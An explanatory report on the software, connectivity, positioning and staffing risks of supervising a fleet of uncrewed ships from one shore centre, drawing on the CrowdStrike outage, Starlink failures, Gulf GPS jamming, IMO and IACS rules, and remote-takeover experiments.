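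Several checks could have caught the mismatch. The automated tests used twelve cases, all with a wildcard in the 21st field. The checking program approved the new rule because it was written for a sensor that supplied 21 values. The sensor had no safeguard against reading past the end of the list. CrowdStrike relied on the checking program and the success of four earlier rules, and did not yet test every new rule on the sensor itself before release.

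CrowdStrike released the file at 04:09 UTC and withdrew it 78 minutes later, at 05:27. Computers that connected after that were safe, but withdrawing the file did not repair those that had already crashed. The sensor's driver loads early when Windows starts. TechTarget's *CrowdStrike details errors that led to mass IT outage* describes more than eight million systems stuck in reboot loops. A computer that crashes before it can download a correction needs someone on site to remove the bad file.

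Recovery took days. CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024) reports that by 24 July the number of Windows sensors online was more than 97% of what it had been the week before the incident, and by 29 July it was about 99%. These percentages include computers that never received the file, so the share of affected computers back online was lower.

If an update crashes a computer on an uncrewed ship, a technician needs a boat and tolerable weather to repair it in person, and the ship may drift in the meantime. If the ship's fallback state is to hold position, the software that does this must run on a computer that the update did not change. The communication equipment should also keep its old software until the navigation computer has restarted successfully, so that the shore team can still make repairs remotely if the restart fails.

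Some of the differences favour ships. The owner of eighteen ships can wait to update each one until it is in port, and navigation software does not need new detection rules at a few minutes' notice. But ships also receive charts, alarm limits and other settings as data files. An owner should test and stage these as carefully as programs, even though they may seem safer than new code, because CrowdStrike's faulty update was also a data file.

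### What a trial can find

A staged rollout installs an update on a few ships first and on the rest only after a trial period. CrowdStrike adopted this method for its detection rules after the outage, releasing them to successively larger groups of computers and waiting after each step.

For a fault that appears at a constant average rate r per ship-hour, the chance that it stays hidden for T ship-hours is exp(−rT). The chance of seeing it at least once during the trial is therefore

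P = 1 − exp(−r × T).

Suppose a fault appears on average once per 1,000 ship-hours. One ship sailing continuously for three days accumulates 72 ship-hours and has a 7% chance of encountering it. Two ships sailing continuously for 30 days accumulate 1,440 ship-hours and have a 76% chance. Reaching a 95% chance takes about 3,000 ship-hours, or two months with two ships.

| Trial | Ship-hours | Fault once per 1,000 ship-hours | Fault once per 10,000 ship-hours |
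|---|---|---|---|
| One ship, 3 days | 72 | 7% | 0.7% |
| Two ships, 30 days | 1,440 | 76% | 13% |
| Six ships, 30 days | 4,320 | 99% | 35% |
| Six ships, 90 days | 12,960 | Almost 100% | 73% |

A trial of an update on a few ships can miss a fault that would appear often across the fleet. If two ships sail for 30 days without trouble, the owner can rule out, with 95% confidence, only faults that appear more often than about once every 480 ship-hours. Eighteen ships accumulate 480 ship-hours in about 27 hours, so a fault the trial missed could still appear somewhere in a fleet of that size almost every day.

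The formula also assumes that people recognise the fault when it appears. If they dismiss half of its appearances as bad weather or a loose cable, the two-ship trial has a 51% chance of catching the fault instead of 76%. Also, r is the fault's rate under the trial's conditions, so a trial on a sheltered summer route may be a poor guide to the rate in a winter storm.

The chance of detecting a fault depends only on total ship-hours, so eighteen ships would reveal the same fault sooner than two. Staging helps because fewer ships carry the fault when it appears. If the update crashes the navigation computer at the first restart, the owner loses one computer instead of eighteen. If a rare encounter triggers the fault, only one ship may fail at first with or without staging, but with staging most of the others still have the old version and need no repair.

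The illustrative centre might try an update on one ship for three days, then on three ships for two weeks and then on nine for a week, for a total of 24 days. The chance of having seen the once-per-1,000-hours fault is 7% by the end of the first stage, 66% by the end of the second and 93% by the end of the third. During the second stage, each watchstander should have one of the three trial ships, so that a bad update does not send all the calls to one desk.

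### When staging does not help

None of this arithmetic applies to a fault triggered by a particular date, such as the 29 February fault in the earlier example. An owner could install a version with that fault on two ships in October 2026, try it for a year, extend it to the rest of the fleet, and still have eighteen failures on 29 February 2028. Setting the simulator's clock forward is a much easier way to test for such faults.

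A trial can also miss a fault that is triggered by a change outside the software being tested. CrowdStrike released its sensor code in stages, but the mismatch stayed hidden for nearly five months because no rule had used the 21st field. A longer trial of the code in February would have helped only if it had lasted until July. Releasing the July file in stages would have helped because the crash followed so quickly. The centre can test a trigger that it sends itself, such as a new chart edition, on one ship first, but it cannot do this with a change in a satellite signal that every ship receives at once.

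Waiting is also risky when the update closes a security hole. During the 24-day trial, at least nine ships still have the vulnerable version, and attackers may be able to find the hole by studying the correction. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of an attack is 1% a day. The chance of at least one attack in 24 days is then 21%. CrowdStrike distributed detection rules without stages with this kind of urgency in mind.

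An urgent fix can still be tried on one ship for a day first. That trial has only a 2% chance of revealing the once-per-1,000-hours fault, but it will almost certainly reveal an update that crashes at the first restart. The supplier can help by keeping security fixes separate from new functions, because a smaller change is easier to test. The owner may also be able to close the vulnerable connection until the rest of the fleet has the fix. If attackers are already exploiting a serious vulnerability, a one-day trial followed by a quick rollout to the other ships seems better than a 24-day trial.

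### The rules on software change

UR E22 counts a change to an adjustable setting as a change to the system, so its rules on changes also cover configuration updates. The supplier must run relevant tests before installation. The owner, who by default coordinates the ship's systems once it is in service, must ensure that change procedures exist and are followed. These requirements apply only to ships contracted for construction on or after 1 July 2024.

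UR E22 also excludes navigation systems required by SOLAS, the main international treaty on safety at sea. It is unclear whether this exclusion covers autonomous navigation systems, although the International Maritime Organization's Code cites UR E22 as a reference for software quality. Classification societies generally check change records at the annual survey, so unless a change needed prior approval, an inspector may first see its record up to a year after installation.

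IACS's *UR E26* (2023) and *UR E27* (2023) set requirements for cyber resilience. UR E26 covers incidents caused by an offensive act against a ship's operational systems. That could include sabotage through a supplier, but not an honest mistake like CrowdStrike's faulty update. UR E27 covers individual systems on board, though a classification society may accept IEC 61162-460 instead for navigation and radio equipment.

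According to the unsigned blog skynarciss, UR E26 also requires systems to support rollback and restart from a clean, read-only copy, with instructions a crew can follow without a specialist. If so, an uncrewed ship needs a way for someone on shore to carry them out.

Shipowners and equipment makers have their own rules in the *Industry Standard on Software Maintenance of Shipboard Equipment*, published by BIMCO and CIRM, the international association of marine electronics companies. According to BIMCO's summary, *Industry Standard Software Maintenance of Shipboard Equipment*, users must keep a complete list of the software versions on the ship's equipment, and the equipment must be able to display its current version. Ships must also be able to return completely to an earlier version. Without the list, an owner who discovers a bad version cannot tell which ships have it.

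The standard divides responsibility among the producer, the system integrator, the data provider, the service provider and the shipowner. Liberia and Marshall Islands' *Draft guidelines for software maintenance of shipboard navigation and communication equipment* (2025) adapts the standard into a proposal for the International Maritime Organization and covers the navigation equipment that UR E22 leaves out.

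The International Maritime Organization's voluntary Code covers updates to both ships and centres. Under paragraph 5.2.2.4, a ship should have an additional survey after a major modification, which may include an update that could affect the compatibility, security and stability of any software system. The same applies to a centre under paragraph 5.4.2.4. Under paragraph 8.2.5, any change to hardware, software, operations or management should lead to a re-evaluation of the concept of operations, the document that describes the ship's characteristics and how people and systems will operate it.

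Flag states, the countries that register ships, could interpret "major" differently. A lenient one might accept most updates without any survey. A strict one could require surveys of eighteen ships and the centre before accepting a small correction. That would delay security fixes and encourage owners to combine many changes into one large update, which is harder to test. It could also produce a staged rollout by accident, since surveyors are unlikely to visit eighteen ships on the same day.

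Neither the Code nor UR E22's chapter on managing changes requires an owner to try an update on part of a fleet first. BIMCO's summary of the industry standard does not mention this either. An owner could follow UR E22 on each of eighteen ships, with tests, records and a working rollback, and still update them all on the same night. A flag state could prevent this without a new rule, because paragraph 6.4.1 of the Code allows it to attach operating conditions when it approves a ship. For example, it could limit how many of an owner's ships may receive the same update on one day, and check compliance from the change records.

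## Loss of satellite links, positioning or the centre itself

All eighteen ships in the illustrative fleet rely on communication satellites, positioning satellites and one building on shore. If any of these fails, many ships can lose the same service at the same moment, even if their own software has no faults. An owner can limit the risk from a software update by installing it on one ship first, but cannot stagger a satellite outage in this way.

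### Communication links

A ship that loses its link to shore still has its radar, cameras, position and approved voyage plan, so it can keep navigating. But nobody on shore can see what it is doing, override its software or approve a new route. If the watchstander normally talks to other ships through the ship's own radio, calls from those ships go unanswered. The centre has only the ship's last reported position and its voyage plan.

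On 24 July 2025, SpaceX's satellite internet service, Starlink, failed worldwide for about two and a half hours. Traffic was at 16% of its normal level, according to data from the monitoring group NetBlocks cited by the telecoms outlet Capacity. Starlink had more than six million users in roughly 140 countries and territories (Daily Maverick, 2025). A ship making 12 knots would cover about 30 nautical miles during an outage of that length.

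*Starlink Outage Analysis* (2025), by ThousandEyes, which monitors internet traffic, explains how one fault could spread so far. The satellites move quickly, so a user's terminal must keep switching between them. Central software directs the switches and routes the data. ThousandEyes inferred that this software had failed because every region went down together. Broken satellites would have caused gaps that moved around the world as the satellites completed their orbits of 91 to 95 minutes. During the outage, many terminals searched for a satellite without finding one, while others reached a ground station but could not send data beyond it.

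SpaceX blamed a failure of the internal software that operates its core network. ThousandEyes also cites an industry report that SpaceX told resellers an upgrade to its ground computers caused the problem. If so, a fleet can lose its links because of another company's update, even if the fleet's owner carefully rolls out its own updates in stages.

Another outage the following month interrupted a US Navy test. MarineLink's *Starlink Outage Exposes Pentagon's Growing Reliance on SpaceX* (2026), a Reuters report based partly on internal Navy documents, describes two dozen uncrewed boats floating off the California coast while operations stopped for almost an hour. Reuters gives only the month, but The National (2025) covered a Starlink outage on 18 August that may be the same one. ThousandEyes observed another global outage on 15 September. The Reuters report mentions no damage to the boats,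 but a cargo ship that lost its link in a fjord would have much less room to drift.

A link can also become overloaded without failing. MarineLink reports that in Navy tests in April 2025, Starlink struggled to provide a solid connection because controlling several craft required so much data. The Navy's safety report also faulted the radios and another company's network system.

An uncrewed fleet could have the same problem if its screens switch to a fuller view whenever a ship is in difficulty. Suppose each ship sends 0.5 megabits per second normally and 10 in the fuller view. Eighteen ships then normally send a total of 9 megabits per second. If twelve get into difficulty, the total rises to 123, and the pictures may freeze when the watchstanders most need them.

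### Why a second provider may not help

ThousandEyes advises companies to combine connections that do not depend on the same control software. A ship can do this with a second satellite network, or with a mobile network near the coast. MarineLink's *Marlink Expands Partnership with Oldendorff through Starlink Deployment* (2026) describes an arrangement for more than 80 ships that combines Starlink with two older kinds of satellite service. The services use different satellites, but Marlink supplies all three. An owner with a similar contract should ask whether a fault at the supplier could cut off every service.

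Links from two satellite providers can depend on the same equipment, even if neither provider's published descriptions mention it. On the ship, both antennas may stand on one mast, draw power from one supply and feed one router. On shore, both networks may have ground stations on the same site, or their data may enter the centre through the same cable.

Competing telephone networks have failed together because they shared a building. Cloudflare's *Online outages* (2025) describes a fire on 7 July 2025 at the Ramses exchange in Cairo, where several operators had equipment. Their traffic dropped at the same time and took two to four days to recover, so a customer who had bought service from two of them for redundancy would have lost both connections.

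A shared component can cause nearly all the time a ship spends without a link. For example, if two links fail independently and each is down 0.1% of the time, or almost nine hours a year, both will be down at once for about half a minute a year. If they also share a power supply that fails for one hour a year, the ship will have no link for about an hour a year, over 100 times as long. Making either provider more reliable would barely reduce that time.

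Under Chapter 17 of the International Maritime Organization's Code, connectivity should remain "at capacity" after a single failure. An owner should set connectivity requirements for each phase of the voyage, monitor the link against them, and have measures ready for when it degrades, including a fallback state. The Code does not define "capacity", so a slow backup link may be enough if the term means what the ship needs for safety, but not if it means everything the ship normally sends. The chapter also calls for redundancy based on the risk assessment, but does not mention many ships losing their links together.

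### Jamming and spoofing

Satellite positioning can fail in two ways. Jamming drowns the signal in radio noise, so the receiver cannot report a position. Spoofing gives the receiver a false signal, so it reports the wrong position, possibly without an alarm. Jamming is easier to handle because the software can detect that the position is missing.

Losing satellite positioning signals, or receiving false ones, can affect more than a ship's place on the chart. Ships broadcast their position, speed and rate of turn through the Automatic Identification System (AIS), so a ship with a false position also misleads nearby traffic. An expert quoted in The National's *Ship captains told to refresh navigation skills as Iran steps up jamming* (2026) warned that people often do not understand how much they also depend on satellites for precise time.

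Interference in the Gulf increased sharply when the United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. Hunt (2026), in *Ships and planes are vulnerable to GPS jamming*, reports several counts:

| Source of the count | Period | Count |
|---|---|---|
| Windward | 28 February 2026 | More than 1,100 ships |
| Lloyd's List Intelligence | 28 February to 3 March 2026 | 1,735 events on 655 ships |
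| Lloyd's List Intelligence | 2 March 2026 | 672 events in one day, up from 350 at the start |

Windward counted more affected ships in one day than Lloyd's List Intelligence did in four, so the two companies must define interference differently. The length of the events is more useful to a designer than these counts. Lloyd's List Intelligence found that each event typically lasted three to four hours, so a ship needs a way to cope without a position for longer than a few minutes.

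Jamming continued after the first weeks, and a witness told a UK parliamentary hearing that it affected 970 ships a day in the Strait of Hormuz in June 2026, according to The National. The strait handled far fewer ships a day even before the war, so the figure presumably covers the wider Gulf. The article attributes the jamming to Iran, but analysts told The Insider (*At least 1,000 civilian ships in the Persian Gulf*) that the United Arab Emirates and Qatar may also have been sources. A shipowner cannot escape the jamming by avoiding one country's coast.

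It is harder to show that interference caused a particular accident. On 17 June 2025, during an earlier conflict, the tankers *Front Eagle* and *Adalynn* collided near the Strait of Hormuz amid heavy electronic interference. The UAE's energy ministry said the next day that early information pointed to a navigational misjudgement by one of the ships. Jamming may have contributed, since a false position makes a misjudgement more likely, but the ministry's statement does not establish that it did.

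Without satellite positioning, a ship can estimate its position from its last reliable fix, its compass heading and its speed. The error grows with any current the ship cannot measure. An unknown current of one knot moves the ship three or four nautical miles during a typical interference event, more than the width of a traffic lane in the Strait of Hormuz. Near land, the ship can correct the estimate by comparing radar with the chart, as in Dittmann and Blanke's ferry design. Open water has no coastline to compare, but it also has fewer hazards.

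Software can easily reject a spoofed position that jumps onto an airport. A false position that drifts from the true one by a few metres a minute is much harder to detect, and eighteen ships with the same detection threshold will all accept it.

The UK's Maritime and Coastguard Agency has told ships to make sure they can navigate without satellites, The National reports, and companies are retraining captains in basic navigation. On an uncrewed ship, a watchstander might take bearings through the cameras. That could work well for one ship, but if the same watchstander had six ships in a jammed area, five would have to wait.

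### Loss of the centre

If the centre fails, all eighteen ships lose supervision at the same time, wherever they are, even though each still has positioning, sensors and perhaps a working satellite link.

The simplest cause is a power failure. Batteries can keep the desks running until a generator starts, but the centre also depends on network equipment in other buildings. Cloudflare reports that a power failure at a data centre in Tanzania disrupted an operator's mobile service for six and a half hours. In Gibraltar, a contractor cut three high-voltage cables and internet traffic fell for more than seven hours. In outages like these, a centre with enough diesel for its own generator could still lose contact with its ships if its network provider's backup power ran out.

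Fire can destroy the centre's equipment, and smoke or a bomb threat can force people out while everything still works. After an evacuation, a ship that checks only whether the centre's computers are responding will continue as though someone were watching it. The check should therefore depend on a person, who might have to confirm their presence every few minutes. The centre also needs a quick way to tell all its ships that the watch is leaving, so that nobody has to hand over eighteen ships one by one in a smoke-filled room.

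An intruder in the centre's computers may be worse than a fire, because the link still works and the commands come from a genuine source. Chapter 17 calls for ships to accept data only from authorised and authenticated sources, which protects against outsiders who imitate the centre but much less against someone who has taken over one of its desks.

Paragraph 12.4.3 of the International Maritime Organization's Code covers a security breach at the centre. Operators should have means to detect a breach early and a separate mechanism to isolate the centre and shut down its communications and control. Each ship should then enter a fallback state until it can communicate securely with a secure centre, or another location, which can be the ship itself, should take control if one is available. The original centre should reconnect only after its security has been restored and validated. The ship's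 security plan should specify where control will go.

The shutdown mechanism has to be separate from the centre's ordinary computers, because an intruder could disable it if it ran on them. But it is also a single switch that can send eighteen ships into fallback at once, so an intruder who can provoke a false alarm might be able to stop the fleet without steering any of the ships. If the watch hesitates over a real alarm, the intruder has more time to send commands. Isolating one desk first would stop six ships instead of eighteen, but this helps only if the watch can be confident that the intruder has not reached the other two desks.

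### Fallback states and where each is unsafe

Under paragraph 8.4 of the Code, a fallback state should protect people, other ships, infrastructure and the sea while the ship returns to normal operation, and should not itself create an intolerable risk. Depending on the risk assessment, a ship may need more than one independent fallback state available at any time. The Code lets designers choose the states but requires them to list the conditions for entering each one.

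A ship that enters a fallback state because its only link has failed cannot notify its watchstander. The centre has to work out what the ship is probably doing from the loss of contact and the voyage plan, so the ship's behaviour should be predictable.

A ship can **continue** on its approved plan without supervision. This is often the safest choice if the next few hours of the plan are in open water, since the ship keeps its steering and moves as others expect. It becomes unsafe if the plan leads into a port, a narrow channel or dense traffic before supervision is likely to return. A ship 20 nautical miles from a harbour entrance could reach it at 12 knots well before the end of an outage like the one in July 2025.

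**Slowing down** by half doubles the time the ship takes to reach the next hazard. But the rudder works less well at low speed, and wind and current affect the ship more. A sideways current of one knot pushes a ship about 5 degrees off its heading at 12 knots, and 14 degrees at 4 knots. In a busy lane, the ships behind also have to overtake.

**Holding position** means using the ship's propellers and thrusters to stay in one place. Many cargo ships have one propeller and one rudder, and cannot do this for long in a crosswind. Strong enough weather will push away even a ship with suitable thrusters. A ship holding position is still under way according to the collision regulations, so it may have to move to avoid another ship. If it relies on a spoofed satellite position, it will move to correct an error that does not exist.

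**Anchor.** An anchored ship needs little power and does not have to steer. Paragraph 23.2.5 says the anchor should be usable autonomously or remotely during a fallback. But the ship needs shallow water, a seabed that holds the anchor and enough room to swing round it. In a storm the anchor may drag. It may also land on a pipeline or cable. Cloudflare notes that ships' anchors frequently damage undersea internet cables, so a fleet that anchors after losing a communication link could damage them too.

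**Return.** The ship goes back to a port or a waiting area. The master has to approve any change to the voyage plan, so the return route needs approval before departure. Turning round in a traffic lane can put the ship across or against the traffic, and the port may have no free berth. If the ship needs a watchstander to bring it alongside, it will also be unable to berth without one. A sheltered waiting area a few miles away is usually a better destination than the home port.

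The right choice also depends on what has failed:

| Fallback state | No link to shore | No reliable satellite position | Intruder in the centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continue | Reasonable in open water | Only with another source of position | Reasonable if nobody has altered the plan |
| Slow down | Gains time | Gains time, but the position error keeps growing | Gains time |
| Hold position | Works in moderate weather | Needs a reference other than satellites | Works if the ship rejects the centre's commands |
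| Anchor | Works in suitable water | Risky unless the ship can confirm where it is | Works if the ship rejects the centre's commands |
| Return | Works on a route approved earlier | Usually the worst choice | Needs someone else to receive the ship |

If "hold position" is the only fallback, it covers a lost link fairly well but a lost satellite position badly. Separate fallback software would not help if it used the same satellite receiver.

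### A dozen ships in one strait

When one ship stops in a strait, the others can go round it. But suppose twelve of the eighteen ships are in the same strait when jamming begins, and all have instructions to anchor in the nearest suitable place. The software on each ship may select a sensible place, but several ships will head for the same one.

A ship 90 metres long, anchored on 210 metres of chain, can swing through a circle with a radius of about 300 metres. Twelve such ships in three rows of four need an area of 1.8 by 2.4 kilometres to keep their circles from overlapping, with no margin for a dragging anchor or an uncertain position. If the anchorage has room for only five, the other seven are left in the channel.

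Holding position has a similar problem. If one ship moves to avoid a tanker, it may come too close to the next ship in the fleet, which then moves as well. A test with one ship would not show this, or what happens if the front ships stop while those behind still have a good position fix and continue.

Ordinary ships will also need the space. During the fighting in 2026, the Joint Maritime Information Center expected ships to gather at the anchorages of the Strait of Hormuz and near ports as operators delayed their transits. The Insider reports that the center warned of restricted room to manoeuvre, dragging anchors and collisions. The crews of those ships could agree by radio where each ship would go, but twelve uncrewed ships without links can only follow the instructions they received earlier.

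An owner can reduce the danger by assigning each ship its own waiting place before it enters the strait, and by allowing in no more ships than there are places. The fallback can also depend on how far the ship has gone. Ships that have not yet entered could wait outside, while those near the exit could continue into open water if they still have a usable position. Giving ships different delays before they stop would spread out the manoeuvres but would not create more space.

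The Code requires a fallback state to avoid increasing the threat to other ships, and a flag state could reasonably count the rest of the fleet among those ships. The Code's paragraph on risk assessment also covers foreseeable events that affect several systems at once. But an assessor who examines each ship separately could approve twelve fallback plans that all use the same small anchorage.

### Backup centres

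A second centre protects a fleet against a fire or power failure at the first, but not against jamming or, if both centres rely on the same satellite network, an outage of that network. ThousandEyes makes the same distinction for ordinary companies, whose emergency plans often cover the loss of a site but not the worldwide loss of a service.

The backup centre needs desks, compatible software, network connections and power. It also needs the current voyage plans, a list of each ship's faults, the fallback instructions and the keys that let a ship recognise a genuine command, all of which are easy to forget. Each ship's certificate record should list the backup as an approved centre, and its staff must hold the right qualifications and know the ships.

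A backup centre should duplicate some parts of the first centre but not others. If its software is too old, it may not work with the ships, but a complete and instant copy of the first centre's computers will also copy an intruder's changes. An owner can reduce this risk by keeping the two centres' passwords and administrator accounts separate, and by storing an earlier version of the data that cannot be altered from the first centre. The backup centre should also have a different power supply and network route, so that one failure does not disable both centres.

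In an orderly, planned handover, the two centres exchange information about the ship, the outgoing master briefs the incoming one, and the ship then starts to accept commands from the new centre and reject those from the old. The Code allows several masters in turn on one voyage. Under paragraph 18.2.5, control should not be lost during the transfer, and the rule that only one place may control a ship still applies.

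These requirements are harder to meet in an emergency. Under the Code, transfer should remain possible during a failure, but a centre without power cannot agree to give up control. If the backup can take control without permission, it may do so when the first centre is still working and the two have only lost contact, and two watchstanders could then try to steer the same ship.

One solution is for the ship to accept commands only from a centre that has recently renewed its permission, for example within the last two minutes. If the first centre goes silent, its permission expires and the backup can take over. Until then, the ship may have nobody in control for up to two minutes and must rely on its own software. Expiry does not stop an intruder, who can keep renewing the permission, so someone outside the first centre needs a secure way to cancel it.

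The new watch also needs time. The Code asks for "sufficient time, resources and procedures" for a new master to understand the situation before assuming responsibility, but gives no number of minutes. The answer depends heavily on whether people are already at the backup. Assume that a watchstander needs five minutes to understand each ship, and that three watchstanders take six ships each:

| Backup centre | Delay before work starts | Last ship under supervision after |
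|---|---|---|
| Three people already on duty there | None | 30 minutes |
| Three people on call, 40 minutes away | 40 minutes | 70 minutes |
| One person on duty, no help available | None | 90 minutes |

A ship that continues at 12 knots covers 14 nautical miles in 70 minutes. Five minutes per ship may be too little if several have already entered fallback states, and a watchstander busy with one ship cannot read the others' logs. The new watch should therefore start with the ships closest to danger, so the backup needs an up-to-date list of them before the first centre fails.

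A permanently staffed backup centre costs much more than an empty room with computers, and could cancel some of the savings that led the owner to share a crew. A possible compromise is to run two working centres that each supervise half the fleet. Both have people who know the systems, but if one fails, the other's workload doubles within minutes.

The Code does not clearly require a second centre. An owner should describe the number of centres and the redundancy arrangements in the concept of operations. The failure of a centre should not put any ship in an unsafe state. An owner could try to meet this requirement with fallback states alone, which may be reasonable for three ships on a sheltered coast with tugs nearby. A backup centre seems necessary for eighteen ships, some of them hours from the nearest tug. An unannounced drill is the best way to find out whether the ships can wait while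 the backup centre's crew gets ready.

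## What loads the watchstander: watching ships and taking one over

The backup-centre example assumed five minutes per ship. In experiments and surveys, the time a person needs to understand an urgent situation and take control ranges from under a minute to ten minutes, depending on the ship, the warning and how the time was measured. It also depends on what the watchstander was doing beforehand, and on many watches they are doing very little.

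The job combines two opposite loads. For hours the ships run by themselves and the watchstander's attention fades. Then one ship needs help, and the watchstander must fully understand its situation within minutes or even seconds. Reducing one load can easily increase the other. For example, giving a watchstander more ships keeps them busier during the quiet hours but leaves less attention for each ship before a takeover.

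### Long, quiet watches

People are bad at staying vigilant, which means continuing to watch for something that rarely happens. *Time Budget for Merchant Ship Control Takeover* (Wróbel, Formela and colleagues) describes it as widely accepted that people supervise highly automated systems poorly, because their minds drift when a task needs no regular action. *Analysis of human errors in human-autonomy collaboration in autonomous ships operations* (Cheng, Veitch and colleagues, 2024) assumes that people stay vigilant for about five minutes and have probably lost vigilance after 20 to 30. A watch lasts many times longer, and at night fatigue adds to the boredom.

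Even an alert watchstander can look closely at only one ship at a time. Suppose that each watchstander in the illustrative fleet looks at six ships in turn for one minute each, so that each ship's turn comes round every six minutes. If a danger appears at a random moment and leaves w minutes to act, the chance that the watchstander looks at that ship during those minutes is

P = (1 + w) / 6, up to a maximum of 1.

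The chance that a regular look catches a danger in time is 22% if the danger leaves 20 seconds, 33% if it leaves a minute, and 100% if it leaves five minutes or more. Regular looks work well for slow problems, such as a battery losing charge, but for fast ones the watchstander depends on an alert. The formula overstates these chances because it counts a glance in the last second as soon enough and assumes that anyone who looks at the right screen will notice the danger.

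### The steps of a takeover

Suppose one of the six ships is crossing a fjord when two ferries approach from different sides, and its software can avoid either ferry but not both. The watchstander has to spot the danger unprompted unless the software recognises that it cannot cope and sends a request. *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human–Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency* (Zhang, Xu and Guedes Soares, 2025) distinguishes between an operator who follows the incoming information and decides when to step in, and one who stands by until the system requests help. Standing by is enough only if the software can recognise its own failures.

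The watchstander then has to find the right ship among six and bring up its cameras and controls. Cheng and colleagues list errors from earlier research, including giving commands to the wrong ship, which an officer on a ship's own bridge cannot do.

Understanding the situation usually takes longer. The watchstander needs to know where the ferries are heading, what the software was about to do, how much room there is to turn, and whether the ship has a fault that affects its steering. They need to know this before they can decide whether to slow down, turn or stop. The last step is to take control and steer until the danger has passed. During that time, the other five ships go unwatched unless a colleague takes them over.

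Failing to notice something seems to be a common error on conventional ships. Müller-Plath et al., in *How Does Maritime Situation Awareness Depend on Navigation Automation and Mental Workload?*, cite a 2002 analysis of accident reports in which 71% of human errors involved a problem with situation awareness, meaning a person's grasp of what is happening around them and what will happen next. The most frequent problem was a failure to perceive something. The figure is old and describes officers on board, who should find it easier to notice things than remote watchstanders do.

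On a bridge, an officer can feel the ship roll, hear a change in the engine or another ship's horn, and look out of the window. Lynch writes in *Investigating decision-making in human-machine teams* that remote operators lack these physical cues and depend more on technology. A camera image shows a ferry's direction well but its distance less well, and an operator on shore cannot feel the ship tilt when its cargo shifts. An owner can add microphones and motion sensors, but a watchstander can listen to only a limited number of ships at once. In a trial described in *Human factor issues during remote ship monitoring tasks*, six people supervised simulated cargo ships from a prototype centre. The limits of human perception still caused problems, even though the researchers assumed that the technical components were reliable.

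### How researchers measure workload

The most common questionnaire is the Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), which NASA's Ames Research Center developed in the 1980s. After a session, participants rate six items: mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort, frustration and their own performance. They then go through all 15 possible pairs of items and choose the one in each pair that contributed more to the workload. The number of times they choose an item is its weight w, and the overall score is the weighted average of the ratings r:

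W = (w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + w₆r₆) / 15.

In an invented example, a watchstander uses a scale of 0 to 100 to rate mental demand 80, time pressure 70, effort 60, frustration 50, performance 30 and physical demand 10, and gives them weights of 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0. The weighted score is 66, while the plain average would be 50. With the weights, the low physical demand of a desk job doesn't mask its mental demand. But the score covers the whole session, so a session with 29 dull minutes and one frantic minute may get an unremarkable score.

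Other measures have different gaps:

| Measure | What it records | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Questionnaire | How demanding the session felt | Short peaks, and strain that people do not recognise |
| Brain recording (EEG) | Electrical activity at the scalp, many times a second | The reason for a change, which may be a tense jaw muscle |
| Reaction time | How soon a person takes control | Whether they understood the situation |
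| Task errors | Collisions, near misses and wrong commands | The strain on someone who still copes but has nothing in reserve |

Owners care most about errors, but errors are rare in normal service. An experimenter therefore has to stage a crisis within the hour, and participants who expect one are probably more alert than a watchstander on an ordinary night.

### What makes a takeover fail

The most detailed test is an experiment at the Norwegian University of Science and Technology (NTNU) in Trondheim. Its 32 participants, 16 licensed navigators and 16 people who regularly played computer or console games, supervised a simulation of milliAmpere2, an 8.4-metre passenger ferry that the university built to cross a 100-metre-wide canal. *Human factor influences on supervisory control of remotely operated and autonomous vessels* (Veitch, Alsos and colleagues, 2024) reports the whole experiment,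 and Cheng and colleagues analyse its collision scenario.

In that scenario, the ferry detects a boat 40 metres away and stops to let it pass. This leaves the ferry in the path of a second boat, which will hit it unless the participant takes over. The researchers varied five factors and tested how each affected takeover time. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if the factor had no effect. The researchers counted p-values below 0.05 as significant.

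| Factor | The two conditions | Effect on time to take over |
|---|---|---|
| Time available | 20 or 60 seconds | Significant (p < 0.0001) |
| Decision support | With or without an advance warning | Significant (p = 0.007) |
| Complexity | One ferry and fewer than ten other boats, or three ferries and fifteen | Significant (p = 0.035) |
| Monitoring beforehand | 5 or 30 minutes | Not significant (p = 0.16) |
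| Background | Navigator or gamer | Not significant (p = 0.99) |

The combinations are more revealing than the separate effects. These are the shares of takeovers that came in time to prevent the collision:

| | 20 seconds, with warning | 20 seconds, no warning | 60 seconds, with or without warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| One ferry | 100% | 75% | 100% |
| Three ferries | 75% | 0% | 100% |

With 20 seconds, most participants could cope with either three ferries or a missing warning, but none could cope with both. Cheng and colleagues do not give the number of runs behind each percentage. Every percentage is a multiple of 25, so some may rest on only four runs, and the 0% is not a reliable estimate for a real centre. The three-ferry condition also had more traffic, so the effect of the extra ferries cannot be separated from the effect of the traffic.

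A takeover can happen in time and still go badly. Cheng and colleagues count a takeover as adequate if both boats were still more than about 15 metres away, the combined length of boat and ferry, when the participant took control. Using a statistical model, they estimate a 69% chance of an adequate takeover with 60 seconds available and a 20% chance with 20 seconds. Every takeover with 60 seconds available came in time, but by this estimate nearly a third were inadequate. A centre that records only how quickly its staff press the button would count these as successes.

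Monitoring time had a weaker effect than theory predicts. Veitch and colleagues found that it affected boredom but had only minor effects on performance. Cheng and colleagues found a significant effect on the quality of takeovers, but quality did not clearly decline with longer monitoring. Among participants who took over before a collision, those who had monitored for 30 minutes kept a safe distance from both boats more often than those who had monitored for five. With 20 seconds available, 50% of the 30-minute group and none of the five-minute group did so, compared with 33% and 25% when 60 seconds were available.

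These results don't show that long watches are harmless. The researchers required participants to keep watching the screens and made sure they could see and hear any request, so the experiment ruled out some of the most likely effects of boredom, such as a watchstander reading a phone or missing an alarm. Half an hour in a laboratory is also weak evidence of how someone would perform in the sixth hour of a night watch.

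*Human Factor Influences on Supervisory Control of Remotely Operated and Autonomous Vessels*, a preprint by Veitch, Alsos and Cheng (2023), reported that participants' background as gamers or navigators interacted with the number of ferries and with decision support, in the gamers' favour. The published paper concludes that neither group excelled. This later conclusion seems safer, because five factors form ten pairs, and ten independent tests would have a 40% chance of producing at least one significant result even if no pair had a real effect. But it applies to steering a small ferry across a canal with a joystick, which gave the navigators little chance to use their knowledge of heavy ships, weather and radio procedure.

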